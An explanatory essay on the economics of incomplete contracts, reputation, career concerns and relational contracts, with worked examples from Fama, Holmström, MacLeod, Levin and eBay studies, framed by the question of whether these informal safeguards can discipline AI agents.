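# Reputation, career concerns and relational contracts: what disciplines human workers, and what can replace it for AI agents

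## What keeps people honest when a contract cannot cover everything?

Economists study reputation, career concerns and relational contracts as informal safeguards because much ordinary work goes well even though no court could make the worker do it well. An employee or independent contractor may have some room to cut corners on work done for a principal, the person or organisation that assigned it. Often the worker resists for fear of losing a good name, a better job later on, or a profitable relationship. Principals now give similar work to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, and it is not obvious that any of the three safeguards works for them.

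A software contractor agrees to test a program thoroughly before delivering it to a client who is not a programmer and will not read the test logs. Skipping half the tests would save the contractor several days, and the program would probably run well enough for months. If a fault turned up the next year, the client would struggle to tell whether the missing tests would have caught it. Many contractors would run all the tests anyway, and fear of a lawsuit cannot be the main reason, because the client would have little to sue over.

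### Why contracts leave gaps

An incomplete contract leaves open what the parties must do in some situations that may arise. Tirole (1999) wrote that almost every economist would agree that real contracts are, or at least appear, quite incomplete. Hart (2017) gave the standard illustration in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. A power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can list in advance the ones that will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce. The mine may then be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant has no good alternative supplier.

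Hart sees the same pattern in private prisons. Governments write elaborate contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. But Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts leave the quality of the guards largely unspecified, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified ones. Even a very long contract can have important gaps. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, point to a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union whose gaps the two sides covered with informal agreements.

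Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the event, and others because no outsider could confirm what happened. Economists therefore call something observable if the parties can see it themselves, and verifiable if they could prove it to a court or another outside party. A client may see at once that a consultant's report is lazy, but a judge who reads it two years later can establish little beyond its length and delivery date. Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. The contractor's skipped tests are harder still to deal with, because only the contractor knows about them, so the client cannot even complain.

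Going to court also costs money. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006) compares a defect worth $100 with one worth $10,000. Collecting $100 through the courts costs far more than $100, so nobody expects a court to enforce that payment. A buyer will probably pursue a seller for $10,000. In the paper's model, a promised payment is legally enforceable only if the parties have already paid to write the term down and the payment is at least as large as the cost of collecting it. A client therefore cannot rely on the courts to discipline a worker whose work is slightly poor every month but never bad enough to justify a lawsuit, even when the client has all the evidence.

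In theory, a contract can be designed to work even when a court cannot verify the facts it depends on. Hart explains a scheme by Maskin and Tirole in which the mine's manager announces her cost of supplying the coal. If the plant's owner believes that the true cost is lower, he can challenge her, and she pays a large fine to a third party. She is then offered a price halfway between her figure and his. She would lose money at that price if her figure were true, so accepting it shows that she lied, and the plant's owner receives the fine. If she declines, he pays a fine himself. Because the manager can foresee this, she tells the truth at the start, and no judge has to measure her cost. Hart knows of no case of anyone using such a scheme, and he suspects that the parties to real contracts are not rational enough to write one.

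### Three informal safeguards

Reputation is what others believe about someone's ability or conduct because of past behaviour, and it can protect people who have never met the worker. Medieval merchants who sent goods overseas had to trust traders who might run off with the cargo. MacLeod, drawing on the work of the economic historian Avner Greif, recounts that the Maghribi traders dealt with this by keeping track of one another's business, so a trader who cheated one member of the group risked losing trade with members he had not cheated.

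Career concerns are the incentive to perform well now because current performance shapes what future employers will believe about a worker and what they will pay. Employers in the labour market mainly want to learn how able the worker is. A junior analyst who stays late to check her figures may be thinking of her next job, though no employer has promised her anything for the extra work. In the best-known formal model, by Bengt Holmström, this incentive is strongest while employers are still unsure of the worker's ability.

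A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because the continuing relationship is worth more to them than cheating. No one else needs to observe whether they keep it. Baker and colleagues find such agreements throughout business, from unwritten understandings between bosses and subordinates about promotion to long partnerships between manufacturers and suppliers. Because the parties rely on their own judgment, they can reward things that no court could check, such as work that both of them know to be good. The principal has to be trustworthy too, because he could refuse to pay a bonus once the work is done, and this limits how large a bonus he can credibly promise.

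Law, monitoring and conscience also keep people honest. Courts deal with large, provable breaches, supervisors catch some of the rest, and some people keep their word whether or not it benefits them. The informal safeguards usually work alongside all three and matter most for conduct that nobody can prove or watch closely.

### When cheating does not pay

A good name, a career and a relationship all deter by the same comparison, between a gain today and a loss spread over the future. Suppose that cheating brings a one-off gain *g*. With probability *p* the cheating comes to light, and the worker then loses a rent *r* in every later period. Rent, in this sense, is what a party earns in a relationship above what it could earn elsewhere. The discount factor *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain in the next period counts today. The lost rents are then worth *δr* + *δ*²*r*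 + *δ*³*r* and so on, a series that adds up to *δ*/(1−*δ*) × *r*. Cheating does not pay if

*g* ≤ *p* × *δ*/(1−*δ*) × *r*

Suppose the software contractor saves $1,000 by skipping the tests, and she earns $100 a month more from this client's steady work than she could elsewhere. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier *δ*/(1−*δ*) is 19, so her future rent is worth $1,900 to her today. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, her expected loss is $950, which is less than the saving, so the threat of losing the client does not deter her. At 0.6 the expected loss is $1,140, which is enough to deter her. The threshold is about 0.53. If she is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier falls to 9, the future rent is worth only $900, and even certain discovery would not deter her.

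The formula simplifies by assuming that discovery happens at once or never and that the loss is total and permanent. In practice, a contractor may win new clients after a bad year. In MacLeod's own model, the worker chooses how much quality to supply. She improves her work until the cost of a little more effort equals the resulting increase in her chance of keeping the customer, multiplied by the discounted value of that customer's future trade.

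In MacLeod's version, *p* is the extra chance of punishment that cheating brings, because careful work sometimes turns out badly through luck. Suppose that the client drops even a careful contractor one time in ten, over faults that no test would have caught. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of dismissal from 0.1 to 0.6, so *p* is only 0.5. The deterrent falls below $950, partly because even a careful contractor's future is now less secure. It was enough to prevent cheating when *p* was 0.6, but it no longer is.

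Keeping people honest is hardest in work where success is rare, such as research or the sale of commercial property. Building on Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, MacLeod considers a principal who judges such work over ever shorter intervals and ends the relationship after any interval without a success. He shows that the incentive to do good work shrinks to nothing, because nearly every interval is a failure whatever the worker does. One proposed solution is to review several periods together before deciding anything.

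Perfect competition removes the incentive that rent gives people to stay honest. The price only just covers the cost, so *r* is zero and a seller loses nothing when a customer leaves. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that the threat of losing customers keeps quality up only if the price leaves the seller something to lose. In 1984 Shapiro and Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to jobs, arguing that an employer can discourage shirking by paying more than the going wage and dismissing workers who are caught. In both arguments, the principal has to keep paying for honesty, even when nobody cheats.

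### What has to be true for the threat to work

The inequality can hold in practice only if the actor cares about the future, others learn how the actor behaved, the record stays attached to the same actor, and others act on that record. People meet these conditions to very different degrees. Some of the best evidence on these conditions comes from eBay, an online marketplace where buyers and sellers who are strangers rate each other after a sale.

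An actor who is about to leave has little reason to protect its reputation. The economists Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback than their lifetime average just before they quit the site. This fits the idea that sellers make less effort once they have decided to leave. But the economists also found that a poor reputation makes a seller more likely to quit, so some of the bad ratings may have led sellers to leave.

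Conduct can stay hidden even where a system exists to reveal it. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating with a bad rating of the buyer, and many buyers kept quiet for that reason. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) reproduces eBay's explanation for ending this, which was that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times more often than buyers did. A rating system that allows retaliation lowers *p*, the chance that bad conduct is revealed, for the sellers who behave worst.

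A record keeps people honest only while it stays with whoever earned it. An online seller who can register again under a new name easily escapes bad ratings. A firm can also buy an established brand name and with it a reputation that somebody else built, a case MacLeod mentions from the work of Steven Tadelis. Most human workers cannot easily shed their records, because a person has one body, one employment history and former colleagues who remember it.

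Finally, a bad record must carry a penalty. Cabral and Hortacsu found that when an eBay seller receives a first negative rating, weekly sales go from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7%, whereas later negative ratings have much less effect. Workers face a similar penalty. MacLeod cites evidence that people who left a firm for unknown reasons are less likely to find a new job than people whose departure clearly had nothing to do with their performance. Prisons lack this kind of penalty. Hart expects competition to work fairly well for schools and hospitals, where poor quality drives customers away, but finds it hard to imagine in prisons, whose inmates cannot go elsewhere.

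### Better choices or better behaviour

A record of past conduct can help a principal in two ways. It helps the principal choose better workers (the selection effect), and it makes workers behave better because they have something to lose (the discipline effect). Only the discipline effect depends on the inequality, and so requires an actor who values the future. Selection works as long as past performance predicts future performance. For example, a household that reads reviews before buying a washing machine gets a better machine, although the machine gains nothing from good reviews.

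Economists have tried to separate the two effects by studying what happened when eBay ended retaliation in May 2008 by allowing sellers to leave buyers only positive ratings or none. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users over three years in five categories, from laptops to model trains. They measured seller conduct using a separate star rating system, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and the new rule did not alter. eBay published these ratings only as averages, so sellers could not tell who had given a low score and buyers had no reason to fear retaliation before or after the change. The star ratings rose significantly, and sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that the same sellers began to behave better, which is the discipline effect.

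Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined the same rule change and found a much larger role for selection. They attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement in the marketplace to selection, meaning that low-quality sellers left or lost market share, and the remaining 23% to 51% to discipline, meaning that sellers improved their service. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. An exit rate misses a bad seller who stays on the site but sells half as much, even though buyers as a group are better off. Klein and colleagues also used a sample that over-represents large, professional sellers, who may have had more reason than most to stay and improve.

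## How does concern for a future career change what people do?

The managers of a large company usually own little of it, so they could slack off or spend its money on their own comfort at the shareholders' expense. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the job market is the main thing that prevents this. In his view, shareholders make poor supervisors because a sensible investor spreads money over many firms and has little reason to watch any one closely. Managers have more at stake, since future employers will judge them by how the firm did. Fama compares a manager to the coach of a team, whose pay may not fall this season if the team does badly but whose later wages depend on the results.

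Fama called the mechanism "ex post settling up", meaning that the manager pays later, through lower wages, for whatever he took from the firm today. He pays in full only if three conditions hold. Employers must be unsure of his talent and his taste for slacking, so that they learn about both from his results. They must use those results sensibly when they set his pay. The wage cuts must also be large enough to cancel the gain from slacking. Fama conceded that this last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so he worked out a case in which it holds.

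Suppose a manager's value to a firm drifts unpredictably from year to year, and each year's results measure it with some random error. The best estimate of his value, which sets his pay, is then a weighted average of past results in which recent years count most. If the latest year has a weight of one third, a manager who slacks and produces $900 too little loses $300 in pay the next year, $200 the year after, $133 the year after that, and so on. These losses eventually add up to $900, so with interest rates at zero he gains nothing by slacking. He cannot escape the losses by changing jobs, because the next employer uses the same record.

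However, a manager who retires after two years has paid back only $500 of the $900. Fama recognized this limit, and noted that when results are very noisy, employers give each year less weight and repayment takes longer. The penalty can also exceed the harm. Fama wrote that young economists can easily imagine that an article's quality will affect their own market value more than it affects the publisher's income.

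### Holmström's model

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper that dates from 1982, built a formal model to find out how far Fama's claim holds. A worker's output in each period is a simple sum:

output = ability + effort + noise

Neither the worker nor employers know her ability, and they all start from the same estimate of it. Employers see her output but not how much of it came from effort or luck. No contract ties pay to results. Employers pay each wage in advance, and competition between them pushes it up to the output they expect, which is their estimate of her ability plus the effort they think she will make.

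In a career of two periods, she makes no effort in the second. She already has her wage, and no later wage depends on what she does. In the first period, good output raises employers' estimate of her ability and so raises her second wage. Employers know that luck may explain part of any surprise, so they credit only a share of it to ability. That share is

var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

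where the variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. An extra unit of effort in the first period raises the second wage by this share, which she multiplies by her discount factor *δ* because the money comes later. Suppose that effort *a* costs her *a*²/2, so that a little more effort costs her *a* per unit. She then works until

*a* = *δ* × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

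With a discount factor of 0.9, a variance of ability of 1 and a variance of noise of 2, the share is one third and her effort is 0.3. The efficient level is 1, since each unit of effort adds 1 to output and more effort is worthwhile until the next unit costs 1. At 0.3, her effort produces 0.255 more than it costs her, about half of the 0.5 that efficient effort would yield.

Employers can follow her reasoning, so they expect an effort of 0.3 and subtract it before they judge her ability. Her effort therefore doesn't make her look more able, but she would lose by stopping, a position Holmström likens to a rat race. If she made no effort, her output would on average fall 0.3 short of what employers expected. They would attribute a third of the shortfall to low ability and cut her next wage by 0.1. That loss is worth 0.09 to her today, twice the 0.045 she would save.

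Career concerns can motivate workers even when no one detects shirking and the job pays no rent, whereas the threat of losing a valuable client depends on both detection and a rent. Competition between employers even strengthens the incentive, because it forces them to pay for the ability they think the worker has.

### Why the incentive fades

Career concerns motivate effort only because employers are uncertain about a worker's ability. If they knew exactly how able she was, they would attribute any surprise in her results to luck, and she would have no career reason to make an effort.

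Over a longer career, effort today raises every later wage, but employers learn less from each new result than from the one before. If ability never changes, employers in the example give the first result a weight of one third, the second a quarter and the tenth a twelfth. The table gives the effort implied by the corrected version of Holmström's formula for a career that never ends and for one that ends after ten periods.

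| Period | Weight on the newest result | Effort, endless career | Effort, career of ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0 |

A beginner puts in more than the efficient effort level of 1, because she gains more from a better reputation than the extra output is worth. Holmström compares her to students who study hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing useful. Her effort later falls below the efficient level as employers learn how able she is. In the ten-period career, it also falls because she has fewer future wages left to influence, and it reaches zero in the last period even if employers are still unsure of her ability.

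The incentive can last if the worker's ability keeps changing. Suppose her ability shifts at random each period with a variance of one third, which in the example is just enough to replace the uncertainty that each new result removes. Her effort then stays at 0.75 as long as her career has no foreseeable end. Without discounting it would be 1, which is Fama's conclusion, but Holmström found that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Employers must always have something new to learn about the worker, which is not so for an AI model whose weights never change.

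*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected several errors in Holmström's mathematics. Holmström had started the sum of future wage gains one period too early, as if effort could raise a wage that the employer had already paid. In the example, this mistake would put first-period effort in the endless career at 1.73 instead of 1.23. Heinsalu also showed that effort fades to zero only if the worker minds even a small amount of it. A worker who doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work will go on doing that much. The results are otherwise qualitatively the same, and the two-period formula is the first term of the corrected sum.

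### Evidence from pay and dismissals

If career concerns weaken with age, a firm should make up for it by tying an older worker's pay more closely to results. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1992) derived this prediction, tested it on chief executives, and found that pay followed the firm's stock-market performance more closely for those close to retirement.

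Kahn and Sherer found the opposite pattern at a single industrial company, where bonuses followed performance ratings more closely for managers with less seniority. Chevalier and Ellison, who cite this result in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), note that the theory is consistent with either pattern, because in some versions career concerns and performance pay reinforce each other. Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, reproduced the Gibbons and Murphy pattern in a model where managers only choose investments and effort plays no part. Pay data alone therefore cannot show whether career concerns make people work harder.

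Dismissals show more directly how a bad result can harm a career. Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 mutual fund managers between 1992 and 1994, each the only manager of a fund that invested in shares for growth or for a mix of growth and income. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he lost the position and then either disappeared from the industry's records or ran less money elsewhere. This happened in 15.5% of the 1,320 manager-years. Some may have left by choice, but few can have retired, since only four of the 98 who disappeared were over 60.

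When a manager of average age, about 44, trailed the market by ten percentage points after adjustment for risk, his chance of termination rose by 7.2 percentage points. For a manager ten years younger, it rose by 14 points. Holmström's model would predict this difference, since employers know less about a younger manager and so learn more from one bad year.

Chevalier and Ellison considered two other explanations. Older managers may be entrenched, meaning that they are hard to remove for reasons unrelated to what employers have learned. Fund companies may also dismiss managers to please investors, without believing that stock-picking skill exists. In one of Chevalier and Ellison's estimates, replacing a manager who had done badly roughly halved the outflow of investors' money caused by the poor performance. The manager faces the same threat of dismissal whichever explanation is right, but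 only the learning explanation supports Holmström's account of why that threat exists.

Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2020), in *Performance Isn't Everything*, also found that fund managers' careers depend largely on past performance. But women were less likely to be promoted than comparable men and had shorter tenures. So employers do not always use a manager's record as sensibly as Fama assumed.

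The evidence that young managers face harsher consequences is stronger than the evidence that they work harder because of them. Holmström cites a study by Medoff and Abraham that compared age groups within the same job categories. Its results suggested that the young were more productive, though he did not think the evidence overwhelming. Chevalier and Ellison call their own evidence that young fund managers earn better returns "fairly weak".

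### Avoiding risk to protect a reputation

A manager who worries about his reputation may make worse decisions. Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa wrote in 1986 that reputation can be "the source rather than the resolution of incentive problems" (quoted in Caruana and Celentani).

Holmström's paper has a simple version of the argument. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50% chance of being talented. Talented managers succeed with 80% of the projects they choose, and others with 40%. If he invests and succeeds, employers raise their estimate to 67%, and if he fails they lower it to 25%. Success has a 60% probability, so the estimate still averages 50%, the same as if he had not invested. If his pay moves in line with the estimate, investing exposes him to risk without raising his average pay, however profitable the project is for the firm. A manager who dislikes risk will say that no worthwhile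 project came up, and nobody can prove him wrong.

The problem is worse when the manager cannot prove how good a project looked. If a project would earn or lose the same amount, the firm wants to go ahead whenever the odds of success are better than even. A talented manager can tell the odds, while an untalented manager's projects succeed half the time whatever he sees. If employers assume that he follows the firm's rule, a success raises their estimate of the chance that he is talented from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. A project with odds barely better than even would therefore lower that estimate to about 47% on average, so he turns it down.

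Employers who foresee this caution will assume that any project the manager does propose looked very promising, so they will judge a failure more harshly, and he will demand still better odds. Holmström shows that the only stable outcome is that nobody invests, even when the manager has no dislike of risk in itself.

Chevalier and Ellison found a milder form of this caution among fund managers. For managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, but each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3, so a bad year hurt a young manager's job security more than a good year helped it. A manager ten years older than average held a portfolio with about 7% more unsystematic risk, which is risk from the fund's own choices rather than from market-wide movements. Chevalier and Ellison could not see the managers' pay contracts, which may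 also have influenced how much risk they took.

Career concerns do more harm than good when a manager's main job is to choose between risky projects and failure makes him look less talented. They do less harm when the job mostly requires effort, because concern for his reputation then makes him work harder, as the firm wants. Holmström suggested that stock options might help, since they give the manager a share of the gains but not the losses, but he did not prove it.

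The harm also varies with the manager's existing reputation. In Caruana and Celentani's two-period model, managers with a poor reputation invest too much in the first period, those with a middling one invest too little, and those with a very good one invest efficiently. A firm may have to pay generously after a bad result to get the right decision. Caruana and Celentani suggest this may explain golden parachutes, the large payments some executives receive when they are dismissed.

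### Following the herd

People also protect their reputations by copying others. Chevalier and Ellison summarise a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which "smart" managers receive similar information about an investment, while "dumb" ones receive random noise. A manager whose research contradicts a colleague's conclusion has reason to fear that he is "dumb", and employers would draw the same inference if he acted on that research. He therefore copies his colleague, and his employer loses the benefit of his research.

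The data on mutual funds fit this account fairly well. Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund's mix of industries departed from the average for its type. For a 35-year-old manager who trailed the market, a mix one standard deviation further from the average than normal added 4.5 percentage points to the chance of termination, on top of the effect of the poor return. If he beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points, which is not statistically significant. Accordingly, managers ten years younger than average kept about 11% closer to the typical mix.

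Even a famous manager could suffer for investing differently from other managers. Jeff Vinik ran Magellan, the main fund of the investment company Fidelity. In 1995 he bet heavily on technology stocks and beat 80% of growth funds. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds and trailed the market by six points. He left Fidelity after the press extensively criticized both choices.

Career concerns need not produce herding. Prendergast and Stole argued in 1996 that young managers might be too bold, because someone who knows his information is good can show it by departing from the crowd. Chevalier and Ellison think this argument fits fund managers poorly, since a young manager probably knows no more about his own talent than his employer does.

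Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that funds that follow other institutions' trades trail funds that trade against them by more than 2% a year, and that the gap is larger among managers with stronger career concerns. They attribute the gap to differences in skill, so it does not measure how much herding lowers returns, and many of the herding managers might have done no better by trusting their own judgment.

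Herding does the most damage when the principal is paying for independent judgment and the copied choice is wrong. It does less damage when the principal wants predictability. An investor who buys a growth fund expects growth stocks, and Chevalier and Ellison point out that she may be upset if the manager does something else, even for good reasons.

### Telling the boss what he wants to hear

Prendergast described a related problem in his 1993 model of "yes men". A firm pays a worker more if she appears to have researched a question properly. Her boss cannot check her findings against the truth, so he compares them with his own impression. If a market analyst finds weak demand for a product that her boss expects to sell well, an honest report may look to him like careless work, so she shades her figures towards his view. As Caruana and Celentani describe the model, the reward that stops her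 shirking also gives her a reason to report dishonestly. A worker who hopes for promotion has the same reason to agree with her boss if he judges her this way.

The reward still does some good, because a worker has to learn something before she can slant her report, and slanting it towards the boss's impression does little harm if that impression is usually right. The harm outweighs the benefit when the boss is badly mistaken and nothing will later show who was right. A weather forecaster has little reason to flatter her employer, because anyone can compare her forecast with the next day's weather. But the analyst's boss may cancel the product or launch it with a different budget, and then nobody will know whether her original figures were correct.

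## How can two parties keep a bargain that no court will enforce?

Career concerns discipline a worker only if future employers learn something about the worker's results. Two people who expect to keep dealing with each other don't need outsiders to see those results, as long as both can tell good work from bad.

Suppose a factory owner employs an engineer to maintain his machines. She would need $12,000 a year to make up for the extra effort of doing the work carefully, and careful work is worth $22,000 a year to him. He can see whether she has been careful, but neither of them could prove it to a judge. He promises her a $15,000 bonus every December if she has done the work properly. Each has to trust the other, since he could withhold the bonus after she has done the work, and she could neglect the machines and still draw her ordinary salary.

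If the job lasted only one year, the owner would gain nothing by paying. The engineer could work this out in January, so she would do the minimum. Their agreement can hold only if both expect the job to continue.

### Where the idea came from

The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported in 1963 that American firms left many of their dealings with each other legally vague. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, retells Macaulay's best-known example, the "battle of the forms". A company orders goods on a form with its own terms on the back, the supplier acknowledges the order on a form with different terms, and nobody reconciles the two. This worried the firms' lawyers, but the buyers and sellers expected to work something out because their firms did so much business together. One purchasing agent told Macaulay, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business".

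Economists later used game theory to find out when such dealings last. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that a high wage can motivate workers, and Clive Bull showed in 1987 that a bonus can too, even when no court would make the employer pay it. Two years later, W. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson worked out exactly which agreements can work without a court. They look back on that result in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023).

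### How large a promise can be

If both sides keep the bargain, the engineer gains $3,000 a year (her $15,000 bonus less $12,000 of effort) and the owner gains $7,000. She would lose the bonus if she coasted, so she does the work if she believes he will pay. If he withheld the bonus, he would save $15,000 but lose his $7,000 gain in every later year. With a yearly discount factor *δ* of 0.9, those lost gains are worth $63,000 to him today ($7,000 × *δ*/(1−*δ*)), so he pays.

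The owner could instead add $15,000 to her salary and dismiss her if she coasts. He would then have no bonus to withhold, so only she would be tempted to cheat. Coasting would save her $12,000 but lose her $3,000 in every later year, a loss worth $27,000 today, so she would again do the work.

MacLeod and Malcomson proved that how the owner and the worker split the future gains does not matter in general. A bargain can survive if the cost of good work is no more than their combined future gains. The owner's share counts because it makes him willing to pay a bonus, which makes the worker willing to work. Salary and bonus only move money between the two, so they cancel out in the total.

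Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extended the theory to work where luck affects the results or the worker privately knows how hard the job is. His analysis puts a ceiling on the promise itself:

largest credible promise = *δ*/(1−*δ*) × surplus per period

The surplus is how much more the two parties get together in each period than they would if the agreement broke down (their fallback). The promise is the difference between what the worker receives after good work and after bad work, whether as a reward or a punishment. If an employer would rather cheat even when he keeps the whole surplus, no other arrangement will make him pay.

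The engineer and the owner have a surplus of $10,000 a year, so a discount factor of 0.9 supports promises of up to $90,000. If there is also a 0.3 chance each year that the job ends for reasons unrelated to either of them, next year's gains count for 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of their value. The multiplier on the annual surplus then falls from 9 to 1.7, and the limit on promises falls to about $17,000.

A bonus of 15 is below that limit, but the owner would no longer pay it on the original terms, because his gain of 7 a year is now worth only about 12 to him. To give the engineer reason to believe his promise, he would have to cut her salary by about $1,800 a year and so keep more of the surplus. If the chance of the relationship ending rose to 0.4, the limit would be 11.7, less than the 12 that careful work costs her, so no mix of salary and bonus could sustain it. They might still agree on less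 thorough maintenance that costs her less.

In Malcomson's version, as with the software contractor, a lower chance of being caught makes the requirement stricter. If the owner checks in only half of all years, the bargain needs future gains worth 24 instead of 12. A job with a 0.3 probability of ending each year cannot provide that much.

Levin found that when luck affects results, the best contract has two levels of pay. The employer can credibly promise only a limited bonus, so he does best to pay all of it for any result above some mark and none below it. When only the worker knows how hard the job is at a given time, the employer may do best to ask for the same effort whatever the difficulty, even though more effort would be worthwhile in easy periods.

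Benjamin Klein used a similar limit to explain why General Motors took over Fisher Body, which made the bodies for its cars. The two firms signed a ten-year exclusive agreement in 1919, under which General Motors paid Fisher's variable costs plus 17.6%. They worked well together until 1924. Fisher then refused to build a plant near the Buick factory in Flint, and General Motors bought the company. Klein argues that the investment was too large for an informal understanding to protect, though other economists dispute his account.

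These calculations assume that the engineer would leave if the owner withheld her bonus one December. But the two would still have $10,000 a year to gain by carrying on, so they would have good reason to forget the matter and start again. If he expects her to forgive him, her threat to leave won't deter him. MacLeod and Malcomson describe a solution that Eric van Damme found for a similar game in 1989 and that Levin applied to relational contracts. The engineer stays, but on new terms that give her all the future gains. The owner loses as much as if she had left, and she has no reason to let him off. The solution works if both parties care only about the average amount of money they get, but it may fail if one of them dislikes risk.

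### When a formal contract helps or does damage

Most employers combine informal promises with some terms that a court would enforce. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its workers a fixed amount for each piece they produced. It also paid a discretionary bonus for dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation, which are harder to measure. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) recall in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* that a case study of the company led to their 1994 work on how the two kinds of incentive affect each other.

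Formal incentives on their own can reward the wrong thing. At the American bank Wells Fargo, aggressive sales targets led staff to create two million fake customer accounts by late 2016. In a model by Gibbons and colleagues, a discretionary bonus often corrects such distortions, because an employer who can credibly promise a larger bonus relies less on the flawed measure.

A formal contract affects what an employer can promise informally, because it changes what happens if the informal agreement breaks down. The parties can then carry on under the formal contract alone instead of parting. The better that contract is, the less either of them loses by cheating on the informal agreement.

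Suppose the factory owner starts to record how many hours his machines stand idle. A formal bonus based on that record would produce a surplus of 8 a year, less than the informal agreement's 10, because the engineer would neglect slow wear that causes breakdowns only years later. With the formal bonus as the fallback, the informal agreement is worth only 2 a year more. The table shows the largest credible promise in thousands of dollars, assuming that the owner uses one scheme or the other. Careful work requires a promise of at least 12.

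| Chance that the job ends each year | Limit if they would otherwise part | Limit if they would otherwise use the formal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 42.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 11.7 | 2.3 |

If the relationship has a 0.1 or 0.3 chance of ending, the parties can sustain the informal bargain as long as nobody records idle hours. Once somebody does, the bargain fails, and their surplus is 8 instead of 10. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that even a mediocre formal contract can rule out every informal one, including some that would have been better. An employer in this position would gain if idle hours were too expensive to record.

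A very poor measure can have the opposite effect. Suppose the idle-hours scheme were so crude that the engineer and the owner would rather part than rely on it alone. Their fallback would then be the same as if the scheme did not exist. A small formal bonus might still be useful alongside the informal one. If it raised the surplus from 10 to 11, the limit at a 0.3 chance of ending would rise from 17 to 18.7, because the relationship would be worth more while their alternatives to it stayed the same.

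A principal deciding whether to use a measurable target therefore needs to know what would happen after a breach. The target supports trust if the two sides would still stop working together, but weakens it if the target gives them a tolerable way to continue.

### Agreeing on what was promised

The calculations so far assume that the owner and the engineer mean the same thing by careful maintenance. Suppose the engineer replaces a bearing that would have lasted another year. She thinks this is what he asked for, but he thinks she has wasted his money. If he pays her less in December, she will believe he has cheated her, although he believes he has kept his word.

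Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson argue that relational contracts face a problem of clarity as well as credibility. The parties must share an understanding of what they promised, and they often have to build it through experience because they cannot describe it fully in advance. The 1994 model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides see the same result. Gibbons and colleagues would now call such a bonus "discretionary" and keep "subjective" for measures that the two sides might interpret differently. They also prefer "relational" to "implicit", partly because they doubt that a subtle understanding can work if nobody talks about it.

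In 1995, MacLeod and Jordi Brandts ran experiments in which they recommended to participants how to play various games. When the recommended play was stable, meaning that no player could gain by being the only one to depart from it, people tended to follow it, even if another stable way of playing would have paid everyone more. In complicated games with several stages, many people departed from the recommendations. A shared expectation can thus be enough to coordinate people in a simple setting, but a long relationship has many stages and usually nobody to recommend how to act.

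Writing a promise down can help even when no court can enforce it. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, points out that people set out many such agreements in great detail. If the engineer and the owner kept a list of the checks they both expected, they would have fewer honest disagreements, though neither would be less tempted to cheat.

### What happens when people can recognise each other

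Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested in the laboratory whether such relationships form without outside help. Participants played seven firms and ten workers in a market that ran for 15 periods. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. Effort cost the worker money but earned the firm more than it cost the worker. In one version, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort. In the others, the worker collected the wage and then chose any level of effort.

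In one version without enforcement, participants kept the same identification numbers throughout, so a firm could go back to a worker who had done well. In the other, the numbers changed every period, so a firm could not tell whom it had dealt with before. Effort was roughly twice as high when the numbers stayed the same. Since everything else was equal, the difference must have come from the chance to build a relationship.

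Without enforcement, firms made most of their offers privately to particular workers instead of announcing them to the whole market. The two sides split the gains equally. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship, which was a powerful threat. The relationships that lasted combined generous pay with high effort.

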